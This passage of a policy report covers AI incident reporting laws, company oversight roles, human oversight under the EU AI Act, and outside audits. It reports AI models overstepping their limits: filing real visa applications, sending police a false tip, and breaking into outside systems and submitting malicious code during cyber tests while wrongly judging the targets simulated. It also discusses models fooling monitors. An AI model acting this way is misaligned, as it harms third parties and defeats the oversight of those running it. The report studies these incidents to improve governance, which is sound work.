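Small changes to the story move these dates. If staff shut the agent down at 09:20 and no patient is still in danger, California's 24-hour duty arguably never arises, and the earliest American deadline is Thursday. If the engineer first suspects a human intruder and establishes only on Wednesday at 15:00 that the model did it, a 72-hour clock that starts with confirmation would run until Saturday at 15:00, 54 hours later than one that started on Monday. New York's 2025 text also started the clock once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so a company could not gain time by prolonging its investigation.

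### Near misses and events during testing

Suppose the pumps have a built-in limit and reject the new settings. Nobody is hurt, so California's category for loss of control no longer applies. The event might still qualify as deception, but only if the agent deceived its developer and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Code, the break-in might still be a serious cybersecurity breach. If the hospital's firewall had also stopped the agent, the developer would probably have nothing to report, although its own controls had failed just as badly.

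SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because testers would otherwise have to file a report every time a test succeeded in provoking deception. But a test can also affect people who are not part of it. SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. If nobody is injured, an event like this is unlikely to fit any of California's four categories.

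A federal document of 16 October 2026 covers both gaps, but only as voluntary advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The definition covers development and testing as well as ordinary use, whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The case of the agent that the firewall stopped would qualify at least as a near miss.

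The agencies leave out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Hoefer (2026) defends this exclusion in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, arguing that an agent that crosses a boundary on its own has a different fault from one that somebody tricked. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but a duty to notify victims should not depend on it, because a hospital with broken pumps needs the same warning in either case.

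The definitions also leave out many developers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may report incidents with its smaller models but does not have to, and a company that makes only small models has no reporting duty. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, argues that smaller, openly available models and the agents built on them also urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

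### Twenty visa applications

An event in 2026 tested these definitions in practice. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

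Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

California, New York and the Code would probably not have required a report on the visa applications. Nobody was injured, and the model didn't deceive its developer to escape monitoring. The episode does look like a control incident, as Hoefer notes, because the model left its practice environment for a live government service. If New York's deadline had been in force and had covered the event, Anthropic would have missed it, since at least eight days passed between discovery and notice. But most of the delay came before discovery, as the first application had been in the State Department's system for about four months by the time Anthropic knew of it.

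A deadline that starts with discovery cannot shorten the delay before discovery. The break-in of January 2026 is a starker example. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such events but missed a separate batch, and found the case only in August, while gathering material for METR. The 15 days would have started about seven months after the event. A company can also keep the deadline from ever starting by not looking for incidents, much as Coglianese and Lazer's company avoids planning that might oblige it to act. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to search. The Code requires developers to have methods for identifying serious incidents, and the federal practices recommend that they monitor agents and check that the monitors work.

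### The task force's response

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force replied on 9 October, telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and prevent similar incidents. They said they would not tolerate delayed notification or failure to take responsibility, and called the process "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the order as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

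The statement has large gaps as an obligation. It identifies who must report and sets a rough deadline ("immediately"), but it covers "incidents involving their models" without defining an incident. Read literally, that includes a chatbot giving someone the wrong train time. The task force named no penalty, and Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no authority from Congress. No court could fine a company for ignoring the order, but the company would risk its relations with the government, which matter a great deal if it wants federal contracts.

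At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, the job of setting up a warning system. Stan reports that the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk that covers "model control and accountability".

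The agencies' voluntary practices appeared the next day. They advise companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly, and to preserve evidence and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. When the task force returned to the subject on 12 November, it was discussing standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). None of the dates that the six signatories of the Accord accepted in December is for incident reporting.

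Companies have also acted on their own. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). Anthropic switched off some live web access in its tests and added oversight (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic's changes probably do more to prevent another unintended visa application than faster reporting would.

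### Models at work inside the company

The quarterly summaries in California and New York cover risks from internal use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer should disclose about such use. They propose questions about models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's core systems. The questions also cover models available to the public, because these can do equally sensitive work inside the company.

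| Category | Example of a question | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack? | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and see new dangers early. | Rivals learn about the company's research strategy and may speed up their own work. |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Outsiders can judge how much damage an internal accident could do. | The company gives away its working methods and may attract criticism for weak oversight. |
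| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Outsiders gain evidence about the safeguards, and experts can find flaws in them. | An attacker or a misaligned model could use the details to evade the safeguards. |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid, and who has access? | Outsiders can check whether the company has prepared for misuse by insiders. | The company may examine itself less closely, to avoid having bad news to report. |

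Charnock and colleagues would handle most of the risks by giving the public a general or redacted version of each report and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the details. They accept that this cannot remove a company's fear of how a regulator might judge its practices. For a company unwilling to answer every question, they prioritise four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process human experts review.

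They recommend a new report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a developer could begin using a much stronger model the day after filing and not report it for three months. Requiring a report after each change closes that gap but relies on the company to decide which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues mention that a change could be defined as significant if it invalidates the company's previous safety case.

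The scheme's main weakness, as its proponents admit, is that outsiders can hardly check a report about systems they cannot see. The proponents think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. But this deterrent works only if someone later gets access to the facts. As an example of such access, the proponents cite a METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the evaluators use their most capable internal models.

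Some campaigners want Congress to make such disclosure compulsory. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Employees as a second route

Every report discussed so far depends on the company to write it. An employee who knows that a report is false or missing can say so, but is unlikely to if it means losing their job. SB 53 therefore prohibits frontier developers from stopping certain employees from passing on information, or punishing them for doing so.

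The protection covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

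These limits exclude a salesperson who overhears that the company has hidden a test result, and a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper. California's general employment law may still protect the salesperson if they report a breach of law to the authorities. The narrow definition of an incident also limits whistleblowers. If the law did not require a company to report something like the visa applications, an employee who disagrees with its decision not to report them has no violation to disclose. To gain this protection, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the episode revealed a danger of catastrophe.

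CSIS found whistleblower protection in most of the nine frameworks it compared, but not in the RAISE Act. New York's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting workers in any industry who report illegal or dangerous conduct. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Under certain conditions, it also protects people who go public.

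### What reporting costs

Making companies report more, including every near miss, would help close the gaps only if someone has time to read the reports. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. But suppose six developers each file 200 near misses a month and an analyst needs four hours for each. That makes 4,800 hours of work a month, enough for about 30 full-time analysts, before any follow-up. An office with five analysts would fall behind in the first week, and an important report might sit unread in the backlog.

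A drafter can limit the volume of reports by asking for serious incidents within hours and near misses in a monthly summary. This requires a common severity scale, which does not yet exist. The federal practices require each company to set its own criteria, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work, so one company might rate an incident as minor when another would rate it as serious.

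Detailed reports are also dangerous to store. A full account of how an agent got past a monitor shows others how to do it again, and a regulator that collects such accounts from every developer becomes an attractive target for spies. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through records requests, but hackers could still steal them. The first notice of an incident rarely needs technical detail, so a reporting rule can leave the full account with the company and give officials the right to inspect it there.

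Companies also have a legal reason to write as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which helps prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A law could bar lawyers from using the report in court but let them prove the same facts with other evidence. That would encourage candour, but victims might find it harder to learn where to look for that evidence.

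Who receives the reports also matters. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates frontier models, helped write the October practices under its new name, CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, though the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A company in a dispute with the administration might hesitate to report its worst failures to the centre.

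Who should do what once a report arrives is also unsettled. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a federal workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the questions they left for future work, including how to share information about incidents and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. In the invented case of the drug pumps, the Office of Emergency Services might receive the report on time but have no agreed procedure for warning the other hospitals that use the model.

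## Giving named people the power to oversee and to stop

A law can require "the developer" to test a model, but an employee has to run the test, and someone has to call off the release if the model fails. If the company never assigns these jobs, its engineers and lawyers may each assume that the other group is watching a risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggests closing such gaps with a scheme that banks and many other companies already use. Once a hospital is using the model, someone also has to monitor what it does, and that job is harder to design.

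### Three lines inside one company

The three lines model separates the people who take a risk from the people who question them, and adds auditors who check both. In an AI company it would work as follows:

- The research and product teams are the first line. They build the model, test it and reduce its risks, so they know the most about it and have the most direct power over it. They report through their managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting that executive's job between two people, because this can dilute responsibility.
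- The risk and compliance staff are the second line. They lend the research teams legal and technical expertise, draft policies, and monitor and challenge the way the teams handle risk. They rely on the teams' reports and on indicators such as the number of incidents. The risk staff report to a chief risk officer.
- Internal audit is the third line. Its auditors work for the company but independently of its managers. They examine whether everyone else is managing risk properly, can commission outside audits or simulated attacks, and report any failings to the board of directors.

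A research lead who has spent a year on a model understands it better than anyone and probably also wants to see it released. The risk staff have no stake in its release, but they may not know enough to spot a weak test. They may also, without realising it, see only what the research teams choose to show them. Critics cited by Schuett say that dividing oversight among several groups can create false confidence, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

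In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey measured what managers believed, and the companies do not build AI. At the end of 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the model, though the big companies had internal auditors.

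### The risk officer and the board

The chief risk officer is the one person who answers for the whole risk management process. In Schuett's design, the officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The second reporting line matters when the chief executive wants to ignore a warning. But under the model, risk staff are entitled only to monitor and challenge, so a company that wants its risk officer to be able to stop a release has to grant that power separately.

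The board can do much more, such as replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, blocking a partnership or reorganising how the company handles risk. Its weakness is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, so the head of internal audit reports directly to the board's audit committee. The board committee that the White House Accord calls for would have the same weakness if it heard only from management.

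Outside auditors could also inform the board, but Schuett considers them a complement to internal audit. They may lack context, the company may not want to show them unfinished research, and they usually assess the company at only one moment.

### One release decision on one page

The chart below assigns roles for deciding whether to release the model that operates a computer in a hospital. Its reporting lines follow Schuett's, but the power to hold a release and the time limits are invented.

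| Role | Part in the decision | Sees | Reports to | Can delay the release? | Who can overrule the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Runs the tests | Everything about the model | Chief technology officer | Yes, by declaring it unready | Chief technology officer |
| Chief technology officer | Decides on the release and signs the decision | Test results and the written challenge | Chief executive | Yes | Chief executive |
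| Chief risk officer | Challenges the evidence in writing beforehand | Full results and raw test records | Chief executive and risk committee | Yes, with a written hold | Risk committee only |
| Chief executive | May appeal against a hold but cannot lift it | The same as the two officers | Board | Yes | Board |
| Risk committee | Rules on an appeal within five working days, with reasons | Both sides' arguments, and anything it asks internal audit to examine | Board | Yes | Board |
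| Head of internal audit | Checks later that everyone did what the record describes | Any document or employee | Audit committee | No | Not applicable |

Suppose the model takes a destructive step in seven of the 500 test tasks, but the obligation allows only five. The chief technology officer believes that a fault in the test caused two of the seven and wants to release the model on Friday. The risk officer cannot confirm the fault and issues a hold. The chief executive appeals, and the committee asks internal audit to examine the two disputed tasks. If the fault was real, the committee can lift the hold and record why. If it wasn't, the release stays on hold, because the committee cannot waive the company's obligation.

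If the committee fails to meet within five days, the hold continues. If the hold lapsed instead, an executive who wanted the release would only need to keep two directors away from the meeting. The head of internal audit cannot delay a release, because an auditor who did so would later have to audit that decision.

A hold costs money, and a timid risk officer could use it too often. The appeal limits the delay to a few days unless the committee agrees with the officer. But the officer is more likely never to use the power, especially if the officer's bonus depends on revenue from the release.

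### Watching a system at work

A committee can spend a week reviewing a release. Once released, the model may take thousands of actions in a week, and the person watching it may have seconds to judge each one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems, addresses this situation.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

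- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer, such as the hospital, to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

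An overseer can prevent harm only if they can see what matters and have the time, authority and skill to act on it. Articles 14 and 26 provide for some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | What the two articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | A system that its overseer can monitor and interpret | Whether the overseer has any source of information besides the system's own output |
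| Time | A way to interrupt the system | How many decisions one person may oversee, and how long each needs |
| Authority | The ability to override and stop, given to someone with authority | What happens to an overseer whose stop proves costly and unnecessary |
| Skill | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias | Whether anyone tests if the overseer catches errors |

Lack of time is the largest obstacle to oversight. Suppose one clerk has to approve all 1,200 actions that the hospital's model proposes in an eight-hour shift. Without a break, the clerk has 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the clerk can do only 240. The hospital could hire four more clerks or require approval only for irreversible actions. If 5% of the actions are irreversible, one clerk can check all 60 in two hours. The hospital then needs a reliable way to identify those actions, because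 if the software labels a permanent deletion as reversible, the clerk will never see it.

### What happens when people check automated advice

Training appears to help less than Article 26 assumes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower in the second group. No group worked without advice, so the trial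 does not establish whether the chatbot helps or harms overall.

Experience partly protects overseers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital therefore does better to appoint a senior radiologist as overseer than a trainee, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

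People may also lose skill by working with a system they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to find growths. The share in which doctors found a growth that could become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, an overseer who was competent when appointed may not be competent a few months later.

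Other findings are less discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. Most of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, and few resemble an emergency in which someone has to shut a system down.

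An overseer can even increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system gets 20 decisions in 1,000 wrong. Its overseer corrects 12 of them but also reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors. The total rises from 20 to about 28. That could still be worthwhile if the 12 corrected errors would have killed patients and the 20 new ones only cause delays, but the hospital can't know without counting both the errors the overseer corrects and the ones the overseer introduces.

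### Does an overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and drew a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm because they let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms with the assurance that a person is in charge. For example, a welfare office could use a caseworker's nominal review to justify a fraud detector that is too inaccurate to defend on its own.

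One reply to Green is that human oversight under Article 14 is not meant to excuse a bad system, because the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it and manage its risks. This answers Green only if the authorities enforce those other duties as seriously, and the presence of an overseer may tempt them not to. Green does not propose removing the person, so the reply that this would be worse does not address his proposal. He would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. This adds cost and delay, but it makes the organisation that wants to use the system justify it, and it would reveal that the clerk has 24 seconds per action before the hospital relied on that clerk.

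In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as the crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments confused them. Accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes, but Elish emphasises that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

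Operators can be at fault. A clerk who approves a deletion after reading a clear warning, with ten minutes to think, deserves some of the blame. Elish's argument is about people who take more blame than their control justified. The four conditions help distinguish these cases. If the clerk had 24 seconds and no view of the backup system, an investigator should ask who set the workload and designed the screen. Likewise, naming a risk officer in the role chart without giving them the power to hold a release would make that executive a moral crumple zone.

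### The UK test: evaluator or developer?

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real open-source software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department. AISI had asked models to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. One of the project's maintainers rejected the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

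The evaluator and the developer controlled different parts of the test, so the question of who should have prevented the incident has several answers.

| Duty | Who could perform it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the test can reach the internet | Evaluator | AISI allowed access on purpose and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. |
| Set a solvable task and state its limits | Evaluator | In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had not told the model to stay off the live internet. |
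| Watch the runs and stop them | Evaluator | The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour. |
| Train the model to respect limits | Developer | Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. |
| Set conditions for testing without safeguards | Developer | Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to a list of practices after the incident. |

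AISI could have prevented the harm most directly, because only it could close the internet connection. It had a reason to leave the connection open, since real attackers have internet access and a test without it might underestimate the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Open access may have been a poor choice even though it was standard, and AISI accepts that monitoring built for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

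A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The evaluator therefore needs a technical barrier, and AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

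The same finding counts against the developer, because AISI's open connection does not explain why the model used it in this way. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its account was more specific by the end of August, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed in July to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier publications about its models, which helps its case for openness but also means that it knew of them when it let outsiders test models without safeguards.

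Anthropic's new practices for outside testers specify several things that had been left undefined. Testers should block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state the limits in every prompt, and run a monitor that ends the evaluation if the model breaches them. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic also admits that its own monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

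Both organisations used their power to stop. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was then ready to resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

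But AISI could only stop its own test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also states that it does not seek to mandate requirements. An evaluator in this position can find that a model is dangerous and still have no way to stop its release.

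### A proposal for who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from this separation between the companies that build, the evaluators that check and whoever has the authority to stop. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation has the power to stop a decision, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
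2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What follows once AI systems are developing their successors too quickly for people to keep up with the checking?

An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a description of a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. "Our safety team reviews every release" would fail. A passing answer might be that the company's named chief risk officer has been able to halt any release since 1 March, that she has challenged nine of 40 decisions and changed four, and that outsiders watched a test of the stop in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops could mean either good supervision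 or poor work beforehand.

They propose three measures. First, every important decision would have a written record, made before anyone acts on it, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. Second, a supervisor working inside each laboratory would have the power to halt any action on a published list, such as a training run above a certain size. Third, the laboratory would publish how long each generation of models took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule on what the checkers must finish before the next step. The first measure extends to AI agents, each of which would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

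The supervisor is the most ambitious part. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors also have independent funding, a known series of escalating steps and the power to act. Under their proposal, all the laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the AI supervisors, and the person who can order a stop would not report to the chief executive. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no laboratory has described anyone outside the company who can order a stop.

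People who have formal power may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but did not use the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure not to act if a stop could make a company lose years of work. The rulebook that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would therefore require a record of decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop.

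The best feature of the proposal is the order of its steps. A laboratory can publish its role chart, its decision records and its two times without waiting for rivals or revealing how its models work. The supervisor's power to order a stop comes later, by contract, and takes effect only once enough laboratories have signed. A law comes last, because a laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop would hurt it most. This order is a sensible response to the fear of falling behind. But publication, the only step requested now, would show outsiders who can say no without making that person more likely to do so, and it would leave every decision with the laboratory.

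Naming individuals could also create new moral crumple zones. To guard against this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the wider chain of evidence and objections in the record and judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, whatever its outcome. A fair judgement needs a competent judge, but the independent body they have in mind does not exist yet.

Their evidence is suggestive at best. They collected fifty older arrangements, from football referees to quarantine, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But these arrangements survived and became well known, so we can't tell from them how many single rules never developed into anything lasting. They acknowledge that the theories they cite don't prove the measures will work. Three of the four also declare that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.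 This is a reason to want a trial by someone with no stake in such tools, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The requirement to test the stop would be a good place to begin such a trial. A laboratory could let its risk officer halt a real release for one day, without warning the research team, while an outsider watches. The outsider would learn how long the order took to reach the engineers, whether they obeyed it, and whether anyone above the risk officer tried to reverse it.

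## Hiring outsiders to check

A laboratory that invites an outsider to watch it halt a release also decides how much the outsider sees. Every outside check has this problem, including the audits under the Accord, whose six signatories must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Internal auditors know the company better, but they report to its board, so customers and regulators rarely learn what they found. An outside auditor can share its findings with them if its contract allows it.

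### What the contract must settle

Suppose the developer in the hospital case wants an auditor to check the monitor meant to stop its model from deleting records. Before the work starts, the two have to agree on seven things.

1. The question. "Are the controls good?" has no definite answer, while "Did the monitor stop at least 95% of attempted deletions between January and June?" does.
2. The standard. The auditor might compare the developer's conduct with its own policy, with a law or with a standard that an outside body wrote.
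3. Access to models, records and staff. An auditor who can read the monitor's logs but cannot feed it test cases learns which alarms went off, but not which ones should have.
4. The level of confidence. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, from limited assurance, for which they do less work and report only that they found no sign of a problem. An AI auditor can sometimes give a number instead, such as a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.
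5. Payment. The contract fixes who pays and whether any of the fee depends on the result.
6. Readers. Someone will see the findings, and someone may have the right to cut passages first. It matters whether the auditor can disclose the cuts.
7. What follows a bad finding. The developer might have 30 days to fix the monitor before the auditor tests it again, or it might owe nothing at all.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The observation can be right even though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors.

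The terms of an outside review can vary a great deal even between one evaluator and one client, so knowing that METR "reviewed" Anthropic is not enough to know which terms applied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single document, Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Just over two weeks later, METR published an assessment for which its staff had spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data.

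### Accurate but uninformative

Suppose the developer's policy requires an employee to review every alarm from the monitor within 24 hours. The auditor picks 60 alarms at random and finds that all were reviewed on time. When a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 3/n, so in this case probably fewer than 5% of reviews are late. The auditor can truthfully report that staff follow the procedure.

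But suppose the monitor raises an alarm for only 30 of every 100 deletions it should catch. The other 70 produce no alarm, so an auditor who read every alarm on file would still miss the problem. To find it, the auditor has to make the model attempt 100 such deletions on dummy records and count the alarms.

| What the auditor confirms | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor exists. | A written policy and a demonstration | Nobody reads the alarms. |
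| Staff follow the procedure. | 60 alarms, all reviewed on time | The monitor misses most deletions. |
| The monitor catches deletions. | 100 staged deletions | A real deletion may look different from the staged ones. |

Security auditors already draw part of this distinction. SOC 2, a common examination of how companies protect data, comes in two types. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Desai says that AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer SOC 2 together with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Repeating the tests matters when a model changes between audits.

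A narrow scope can also make an accurate report misleading. If the contract covers the monitor but not the hospital's permission settings, the auditor can praise the monitor even while the model can access every hospital file. Desai warns that customers may take such a report as an endorsement of the whole system, so the report should list what the auditor didn't examine.

### The company's own policy or an outside standard

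Auditing a company against its own policy is easier because the policy already exists and the company cannot claim it never agreed to the criteria. The auditor can catch clear failures, such as a test the company skipped before a release.

The drawback is that a lax policy is easier to comply with. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will spend 200 hours attacking each new model, and they spend 180. A second company promises 20 hours and delivers 25. The auditor reports a failure at the first company and full compliance at the second. A customer who compared only these verdicts would choose the second company, even though outsiders tested the first company's model for about seven times as long.

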